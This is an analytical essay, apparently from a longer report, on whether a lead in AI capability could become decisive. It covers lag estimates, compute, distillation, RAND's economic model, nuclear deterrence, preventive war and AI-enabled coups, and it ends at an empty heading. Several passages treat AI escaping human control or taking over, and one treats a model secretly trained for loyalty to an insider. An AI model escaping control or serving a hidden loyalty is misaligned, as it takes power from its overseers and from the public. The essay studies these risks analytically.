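Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the lag is the figure people are most likely to quote, but it is probably too low. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled data. It counted the open model as level if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time, so a model that was behind 94% of the time would still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly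 higher, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch also found an average gap of 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. A lag of six or seven months therefore fits the evidence better than four. The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers can't optimise for.

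The estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch estimated an average lag of three months for 2023 to late 2025 and four months for early 2026. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. A single new model is poor evidence either way, because the lag is smallest on the day a follower releases a model and then grows until its next release. Lambert notes that every four to six months a new open model leads people to say that the gap has never been smaller.

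In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that the model rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, and took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink.

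Kimi K3 had nearly caught up on the benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, but those didn't test the dangerous cyber capabilities Amodei was talking about. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested these, and Kimi K3 was still well behind. The two institutes gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading models built attacks that could run any code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

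A model that is months behind can still be very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### Who is in front, and what they haven't released

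The lead among AI companies changes often. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5 led in August 2025 with 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November (153.5), followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December (153.7), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February (156.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in March (157.7). Some of these changes may be noise, since GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.2 points and the uncertainty range for each of those two models is about ten points wide. Still, the changes suggest that neither company was pulling away.

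According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

These rankings mostly cover models that the public can test, and in 2026 some of the strongest models weren't public. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February, though perhaps not in its final form, and the company announced it on 7 April. Epoch had no score for it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures to Epoch's scale and got 161, with a 90% confidence interval of 158 to 166. If that estimate is right, Anthropic was probably ahead for much of the spring, while OpenAI still led the public scores.

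Withheld models affect the size of the lead as well as who holds it. scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had what the follower has now) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach what the leader has now). Kimi K3's backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months, based on a preliminary score of 155.5. The forward-looking gap is about 8.6 to 11 months if current trends continue, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview to when Chinese developers match it. Measuring from February instead would add six weeks.

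Mythos Preview does not change the backward-looking gap, because Kimi K3 is at the level of models released before Mythos Preview. This gap is the usual measure, and it can't reflect a jump by the leader, however large, until a follower reaches the same level. The forward-looking gap does reflect the jump, but it is a forecast based on trend lines, and a few good Chinese releases would shorten it.

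The same problem applies to later models. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model it hadn't released, and METR based its estimate of Anthropic's pace partly on three models that outsiders couldn't use. Followers may be holding models back too, so the public figures don't necessarily understate the gap between them and the leaders. But Epoch AI lists unreleased models among the reasons its estimate of the gap may be too low, since leading companies keep some models private for safety or commercial reasons. Scaling01 adds that American companies do more safety testing before release, which may hide another month of their lead.

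### Who has the computing power

Epoch measures computing power, or compute, in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. It estimates that five developers were using the following amounts for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
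| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

No developer uses close to a majority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that five frontier labs together probably used less than half of it, with the rest going to smaller developers, open-weight models and other uses such as choosing what appears in social media feeds.

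Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). A developer can therefore fully control its model and still depend on other companies, including rivals, to run it.

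The developers' share is also rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch, two companies start with 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch doubts that this growth can continue for long without a transformation of the economy, because AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

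Estimates of China's share differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the largest American owners. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, which would be about a third of China's total. Adding them would bring China to about 8% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had sold. Segal compares the performance of AI chip clusters instead and gives China 15% as of May 2025, still a fifth of the United States' 75%.

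China is stronger at getting its models used. Chinese companies' share of the global generative AI market rose from about 1% to about 15% in the year to November 2025, according to Nikkei figures cited in TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026). QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a repost of a Foreign Affairs essay, predicts that American companies will lead in the most advanced services, while Chinese companies will spread slightly weaker, cheaper models around the world and build AI into machines and factories.

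All other countries are far behind the United States and China. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that these two account for nearly all the estimated training compute behind the frontier models in Epoch's database. The think tank Chatham House still thinks AI may become multipolar. It argues that governments no longer want to rely on foreign suppliers, that rising defence budgets will pay for local AI industries, and that a fall in AI investment could shift attention from the frontier to cheaper models that are good enough. It accepts that this is speculative.

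Chatham House is more convincing about using AI than about building it. A country such as South Korea could run open-weight models on its own chips and adapt them for its army and hospitals, and no foreign company could cut off its access. It would still be months behind and would depend on a foreign developer continuing to release models. Segal doubts that middle powers can ever catch up if training stays this expensive and AI starts to improve itself quickly.

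### What spreads capability and what concentrates it

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs*. It seems surprising that companies that spend so much less are only months behind. Epoch AI's Anson Ho looks for an explanation by testing whether a way of catching up helps followers more than leaders, because otherwise it would not narrow the gap.

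Copying methods only partly passes this test. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, although little information was public. But leaders also read their followers' papers. And even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead.

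Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, but they move both to and from the leading labs, which pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mainly helps followers, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Developers can distil a reasoning model with around 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its use of Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Google has made similar complaints. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly prompted Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 times to find out how it reasons. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts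 the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten.

Stealing a model's weights, as China does in *AI 2027*, would be even faster. The thief would have the whole model at once, but would still need chips to run many copies and to train a successor.

Falling prices give many people access to AI about as capable as last year's best models, but do little to help anyone develop the next generation. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

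The cost of developing models, however, makes it harder for followers to catch up. Most of the compute that AI companies use for development goes to experiments, so a follower can't save much by skipping the leader's final training run. Chinese companies face the added difficulties of export controls and weaker chips from domestic suppliers. Ho thinks the gap between the US and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and he quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, as saying that it may be widening.

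Withholding a model concentrates capability in two ways. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, and its owner can use it for AI research while competitors have only weaker ones. Ho thought in April that the research advantage was noticeable at most but would probably grow. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that it has grown.

### Turning months into a capability gap

As with DeepCent in *AI 2027*, the same lag in months is a bigger gap in capability when AI improves faster. To calculate the gap, suppose the leader's capability doubles every d months and the follower is always where the leader was L months ago. The leader has doubled its capability L/d times since then, so it is ahead by a factor of

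2^(L/d)

| Capability doubles every | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

The formula applies only to a measure that can sensibly double, such as the time horizon. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's recent results, the leader's is 2.2 times the follower's with a four-month lag and 3.8 times with a seven-month lag. When the leader's model can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, the follower's can complete tasks of about 18 or 10 hours, respectively. These ratios don't measure how much power the leader has over the follower.

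The formula assumes that followers retrace the leader's path at the leader's speed. If the leader starts improving four times faster, the formula holds only if followers do the same L months later. That is plausible if the leader got faster by using methods that others can copy or AI that anyone can rent, but much less plausible if it relies on models it keeps to itself or chips that followers can't buy. The formula can also overstate the gap, since a follower that knows which ideas worked can skip the ones that failed.

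If the leader's doubling time falls from four months to one, a follower that is four months behind may copy the speed-up four months later or continue at its old pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Follower copies the speed-up | Follower keeps its old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lag 4 months, gap 2 | Lag 4 months, gap 2 |
| 4 | Lag 4 months, gap 16 | Lag 4 months, gap 16 |
| 8 | Lag 4 months, gap 16 | Lag 7 months, gap 128 |

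The two cases are identical for the first four months, because the follower is still repeating progress that the leader made slowly. The lag stays at four months while the gap in capability grows from 2 to 16. Someone who tracks only the lag would think nothing had changed, and wouldn't find out until later whether the follower could keep up. To notice the change sooner, they would need to know how fast the leader's newest models are improving, including unreleased ones.

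## Judging whether a lead in AI can become dominance

A large gap in capability doesn't by itself give the leader power over anyone. If one company's AI can complete tasks four times as long as its rival's AI can, the company may win the rival's customers, but it can't force the rival's government to obey. The Decisive scenario requires a decisive strategic advantage, which must hold against every other actor at once, including states with nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely.

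### From a lead to world domination

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument that a lead in AI could become decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning that supporters of a race now rely on. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. One actor gets ahead in AI, perhaps only slightly.
2. Its AI speeds up AI research, so its lead in capability grows faster than rivals can close it.
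3. Many copies of the AI do most or all kinds of work, which gives the leader far better technology and a far larger economy.
4. The leader turns this superiority into military superiority, enough to overcome even nuclear-armed states.
5. Rivals fail to steal the AI, sabotage it or attack before the leader is ready.
6. The leader stays in control of its AI.

The last two are easy to leave out, but a human leader can't achieve dominance without them. If the AI takes over for itself, the sixth is unnecessary.

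Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more urgent version in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. He argued that even a small initial lead could be decisive, and that nuclear weapons might not protect the loser. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists him among the writers who worry that AI could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile.

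Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage could arise even if progress is gradual and continuous, according to *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. This is possible because a lead of a few months becomes a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up.

### A rival one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea that AI at some capability level would be decisive against anyone with weaker AI. They suggest that level 30 AI might be decisive against level 15 AI but not against level 29 AI.

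If a decisive lead means being 15 levels ahead, whether a seven-month lead is decisive depends on the pace of progress. To be 15 levels ahead of a rival seven months behind, the leader would have to advance one level about every two weeks. If each level took two months, the leader would be only three or four levels ahead.

Their objection is weaker in contests with thresholds. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives the example of planning. An attractive move can be a trap whose harm appears only several decisions later. If the harm appears at the twelfth decision, an AI that can plan 12 decisions ahead will avoid the trap, and one that can plan only 11 ahead will fall into it. A small advantage could therefore decide a particular operation. But a rival who suspects a trap can decline the attractive move, and a rival who loses one campaign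 may still be able to retaliate.

An intelligence explosion could produce a lead of many levels. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no human actor would have the advantage. This is a good argument against racing to dominate others but a weak one against the Decisive scenario, because the AI itself can become dominant.

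### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Tobias Sytsma's RAND report examines when a temporary lead becomes a lasting economic one. He calls this a decisive economic advantage, in which the leader's gains reinforce one another until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time.

His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of their economy uses it) and hardware. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. If both blocs have plenty of chips, the gaps afterwards follow two equations, given here with simplified symbols:

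dT/dt = a·T + p·D

dD/dt = q·T − b·D

T is the technology gap and D is the deployment gap. Both are logarithms, so doubling T turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. The parameter p measures how much the leader's technology improves from using AI widely, and q measures how much better technology encourages wider use. The follower catches up in deployment at rate b. The sign of a matters most. It is negative if the follower closes the technology gap by copying, and positive if the leader's better AI helps it pull further ahead.

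If a is positive, the gap keeps growing. If a is negative, the gap grows only if

p·q > |a|·b

Suppose copying would close each gap by 20% a year, so a is −0.2 and b is 0.2, and the two gaps start out equal. If p and q are both 0.1, the gaps shrink by 10% a year and halve in about seven years. If they are both 0.3, the gaps grow by 10% a year and double in about seven years. The leader can therefore pull away without an intelligence explosion.

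A shortage of chips slows the leader down, because it can't use more AI than its hardware can run. But the shortage can also protect the leader's position. If the leader spends its extra income on chips, it can run more AI, learn more from using it and earn still more, while the poorer follower can't afford to keep up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of them and slowly in the other half. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Reaching that ratio would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

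| Length of head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The gap was closing in only 20 to 24% of the runs, whatever the size of the head start. In the remaining runs, it was widening but hadn't reached 100-fold after 20 years, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

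These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew values of *a* at random between −0.30 and 0.50, so *a* should have been positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. This implies that about 78% of the runs with a positive *a* reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the others. In this model, whether a lead lasts therefore depends mostly on whether AI research is self-reinforcing and whether the leader keeps the gains.

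The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma assumed that AI makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this counts towards the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. If followers could copy everything, the result would be zero. His calculation also describes a steady speed advantage, which would widen the gap by the same amount each year, but in the model a positive value of a widens it by a growing amount each year. The highest values may therefore exaggerate the leader's progress once the gap is large.

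He also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. A strong package of measures, including restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains, kept the leader from becoming 100 times richer in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI research, though the 93% figure comes from only about 80 runs. With self-reinforcing research, the package worked in only 12% of runs, or about 25% if the follower acted early. Even then, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, far longer than the events of *AI 2027* take.

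The model leaves out alliances and loss of control over AI. It assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that copying doesn't get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma also says, rightly, that an economic advantage doesn't imply the power to coerce anyone. The American economy is hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, but the United States can't disarm North Korea without risking nuclear retaliation.

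### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning wealth and technology into world domination. A state with a secure second strike can retaliate even after a surprise attack. To prevent retaliation, the leader in AI would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, disable the system that gives the launch order, or intercept the missiles that survived.

AI might help turn a lead into dominance by accelerating military science. As an illustration, not a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected by the end of that submarine's service. Researchers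 are using AI to look for better superconductors, which could make magnetic detection of submarines more practical, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

A leader that could find all of a rival's nuclear-armed submarines would still have to destroy every one. Suppose the rival has ten at sea and the leader has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. Even at 99% each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The leader would also have to deal with missiles on land.

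Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks rivals could use countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They respond that humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This comparison is a fair warning about an AI far beyond human ability, but it applies much less to a leader whose rival has similar AI a few months later, because the rival could use its own AI to design countermeasures.

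Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they don't stop a competitor from taking over markets, breaking into computers or winning over allies. A nuclear-armed state could gradually become dependent on a much richer rival without having a good reason to launch. Secure nuclear forces are therefore better evidence against sudden conquest than against a slow loss of independence.

Fear of losing these forces could be dangerous even if mistaken. A government that thinks AI has exposed its submarines may launch sooner in a crisis or let computers make some launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for such automation.

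### The time needed to build an advantage

An AI can design a weapon much faster than anyone can mass-produce it. Sytsma uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for building a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think AI is unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Slow progress in robotics would make them harder to produce quickly.

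Construction time matters mainly relative to the length of the lead. Suppose a factory takes three years to build and the follower is seven months behind. The follower will start its own factory long before the leader's opens, so the leader will have the new weapons to itself for only about seven months. If AI cuts construction to six months, the leader's factory will already be running when the follower starts building. Evidence that AI is shortening construction would therefore be an important warning sign. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which this happens in special economic zones.

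Armies also have to learn to use what they receive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's impact on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it.

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays, because software needs no factory and an attacker can copy it instantly. They are therefore the most plausible way to exploit a lead of a few months. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that few cyberattacks have had a major impact, even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities. AI could change that, but to achieve dominance, an attacker would have to cause lasting damage to a government and its nuclear command, not just break into its networks.

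### Theft and sabotage

Rivals can also shorten the lead by breaching the leading company's security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a framework with five levels of security, in which only the highest would protect a company against a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 and doubt that these companies could reach the highest level soon.

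A trailing state with too few chips to keep up could close the gap only temporarily through theft, so it might have to steal repeatedly. AI could also help companies find weaknesses in their own security. How long theft remains possible depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody knows which it will help more.

A rival could sabotage the leader's work without catching up. A successful attack on a data centre could halt it almost immediately. But well-protected projects might withstand covert sabotage, and a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. A trailing state would have to decide whether the leader's AI was dangerous enough to justify risking a war.

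### The race between superpowers

Amadori and colleagues, who described the dominance doctrine, have also modelled a race between superpowers that no international agreement restrains. They assume that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. They expect the race to end in one of three ways:

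- A trailing superpower realises that it will lose if it waits, and attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a highly destructive war.
- The leader completes its programme, keeps control of its AI and gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- The AI escapes human control, and humanity becomes extinct or permanently powerless.

In this model, middle powers can do little. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding parts of the chip supply chain, but the superpowers could probably replace those parts within a few years. A middle power could ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. Even if that superpower won, the middle power would have no way to stop it from violating the middle power's sovereignty.

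Amadori and colleagues admit that outcomes are harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, because access to AI would no longer outweigh everything else. This is a major limitation for deciding between the two scenarios. They model what might follow if AI takes over its own development, but give no evidence that it will. Their claim that the leader's advantage can only grow is also stronger than Sytsma's model supports, since followers who copy quickly enough can still close the gap.

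The danger of preventive war depends partly on how suddenly AI becomes decisive. According to Pruet and colleagues, a trailing state loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but attacking may look like the lesser evil if a small further advance would give the leader a decisive advantage. Gradual progress, which makes dominance less likely, therefore also makes preventive war less likely.

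A trailing state also has to consider whether an attack would work. Suppose domination by a rival would do the state 100 units of harm, a war would do it 50, and it thinks the chance of domination is 80% if it doesn't attack. The expected harm from waiting is 80. An attack that is certain to stop the rival does 50, so attacking is better. If the attack has only a 50% chance of working, the expected harm is 50 from the war plus half of 80 from the remaining risk of domination, or 90, so waiting is better.

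Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine risking nuclear war over computer research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

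*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players of the strategy game *Intelligence Rising* whose states were behind frequently started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its hegemony. This shows that people in that position readily think of starting a conflict, but it is weak evidence of what governments would do, because the players weren't risking a real war.

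States might also decide not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use scores to represent the usual case for racing. A state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. Racing then scores higher whatever the other side does. They lower the score for racing alone to 3 because dominance is uncertain, and the score when both race to 1 because a race is so dangerous. With these changes, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, though racing still scores higher if the rival races. Only the order of the scores matters.

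*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a game-theory model, in which a moratorium can serve each state's own interest if losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough. Powerful AI therefore does not automatically lead to a race. Whether states start one depends partly on whether their leaders believe the winner would keep control of its superintelligence.

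### Seizing power inside one state

Taking over a single state is a much smaller task than taking over the world, because it requires an advantage over that state's army, police, courts and civil service, but not over foreign powers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote about this danger in 2025. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether deterrence between states could make that danger worse by concentrating power.

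A coup normally requires many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep ministries running, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI that can do their jobs weakens this protection, because whoever controls the AI no longer needs their cooperation. Such a coup could happen even if other countries have equally good AI.

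A head of government might openly replace officials with AI that answers only to them. An employee of an AI company might secretly train a model to be loyal to that employee before the army starts using it. A company's leaders might keep a model for themselves and use it to plan and hack better than the officials who are supposed to supervise them. In this last case, the relevant lead is the company's lead over its own government. A developer only months ahead of its competitors could be years ahead of a ministry that adopts technology slowly.

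Slow adoption therefore reduces some dangers and increases others. An army that takes years to adopt AI can't quickly use it to conquer other countries, and its human soldiers can still refuse to take part in a coup. But an army that doesn't use AI for defence may be unable to detect or resist plotters who have better systems.

Nuclear weapons don't protect a state from its own leaders. A foreign attacker has to destroy the arsenal, but a successful coup may take it over intact. The plotters don't need superintelligence, but they do need reliable AI, because a system that fails at one task in five could expose the plot before it succeeds.

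A coup in one country wouldn't by itself produce the Decisive scenario, because other states would remain independent. But if it happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the new rulers could use that country's resources to seek power abroad. Coups could also happen in several countries while AI remained widely spread among them, so the number of states with good AI is a poor guide to how safe their citizens are from domestic tyranny.

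### Questions to ask about a claimed decisive lead

Anyone who claims that an actor has a decisive lead, or will soon have one, should be able to answer these questions:

- **Whom could the leader overpower?** An advantage over one company or one government is not an advantage over the world.
- **How fast is the gap in capability growing?** The answer should include unreleased models and say whether rivals are copying the leader's methods.
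- **What could the leader actually do?** Ask for a specific operation that a rival with slightly older AI couldn't prevent.
- **How would it avoid nuclear retaliation?** Finding most of a rival's weapons isn't enough.
- **What would it have to build?** Compare the construction time with the time rivals need to catch up.
- **Could rivals interfere?** Consider theft, sabotage and war, and whether rivals would notice the danger in time.
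- **Who controls the AI?** The leader may lose control to the AI itself, or to a small group within its own organisation.

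## Estimating how fast capability changes the economy

The last of the five links, from a powerful AI to a changed society, depends on many firms and public bodies. They buy AI to get work done, not to dominate anyone, and they can be slow to change how they work. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a gain of less than 1% over a decade to a doubling of physical output every year. Much of the difference comes from what each forecaster assumes AI will be able to do.

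### Why a capable model may not raise output soon

Suppose an insurer wants AI to settle claims. Somebody has to build a product that can read the insurer's files and send payments. The insurer has to decide which claims AI may settle and who checks them, and then find other work for its claims staff or dismiss them. A regulator may want evidence that the system treats customers fairly. A better model can speed up the programming a lot, but it speeds up the other steps less.

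Rules can cause delays even in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models AI's capability, which determines the tasks it can do, separately from the cost of deploying it, which falls over time. Mistakes can make even a capable AI too expensive to use. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and AI does it for $5, but each AI mistake costs the firm $1,000. If AI fails 10% of the time, it costs an average of $105 per task, so the firm keeps the person. If the failure rate drops to 5%, the average cost falls to $55 and the firm switches to AI.

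Even AI that does a job's main task well may not replace the worker. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. In slides for his project with Kapoor, Narayanan comments that nobody seems to have identified an ability that explains this, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

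### How electricity changed factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors supplied around 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply more than half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity rose unusually fast during the 1920s, some forty years after Pearl Street opened. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

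Before electricity, a factory typically had one large steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. But owners had little reason to replace an old factory that still made money.

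Offices can adopt AI faster than that, because a firm that already has computers doesn't need a new building to use a chatbot. The comparison fits the reorganisation of work better, and fits robots better still, since they may require new factories.

Reorganisation can also make a technology look useless while firms are learning to use it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which measured productivity can fall before it rises. A firm that spends a year redesigning its work pays for thousands of staff hours, but official statistics mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output. One disappointing year is therefore not enough reason to dismiss AI, though a technology that never raises productivity would look the same at first.

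### Adoption in 2026

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, August 2026; Alex Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, August 2026). At that rate of half a percentage point a month, it would take more than four and a half years for half of firms to use AI. Adoption could easily speed up, though, and a count of firms gives a small shop the same weight as a bank.

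Large companies are adopting AI faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier. That could mean the agents have achieved little so far, or that companies are still paying to reorganise. Competition may also have forced companies to pass the gains on to customers through lower prices, in which case the gains would not appear in profit.

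Software gives a clearer example, because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At the upper end, each release involves about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra code may improve existing products or internal tools, which a count of releases would miss. Still, the supply of useful software was evidently limited by more than the writing of code, and people have limited time to try new programs.

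Surveys of individuals find much wider use than surveys of firms, but they often don't measure how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan's slides give the resulting gain in labour productivity as 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour with AI produces about 25% more. At that rate, AI would have to assist a fifth of working hours to raise productivity by 5%. These figures predate today's agents, so the share of hours may have risen a lot since. Agents can also work while nobody is using them.

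### People who don't wait for their employers

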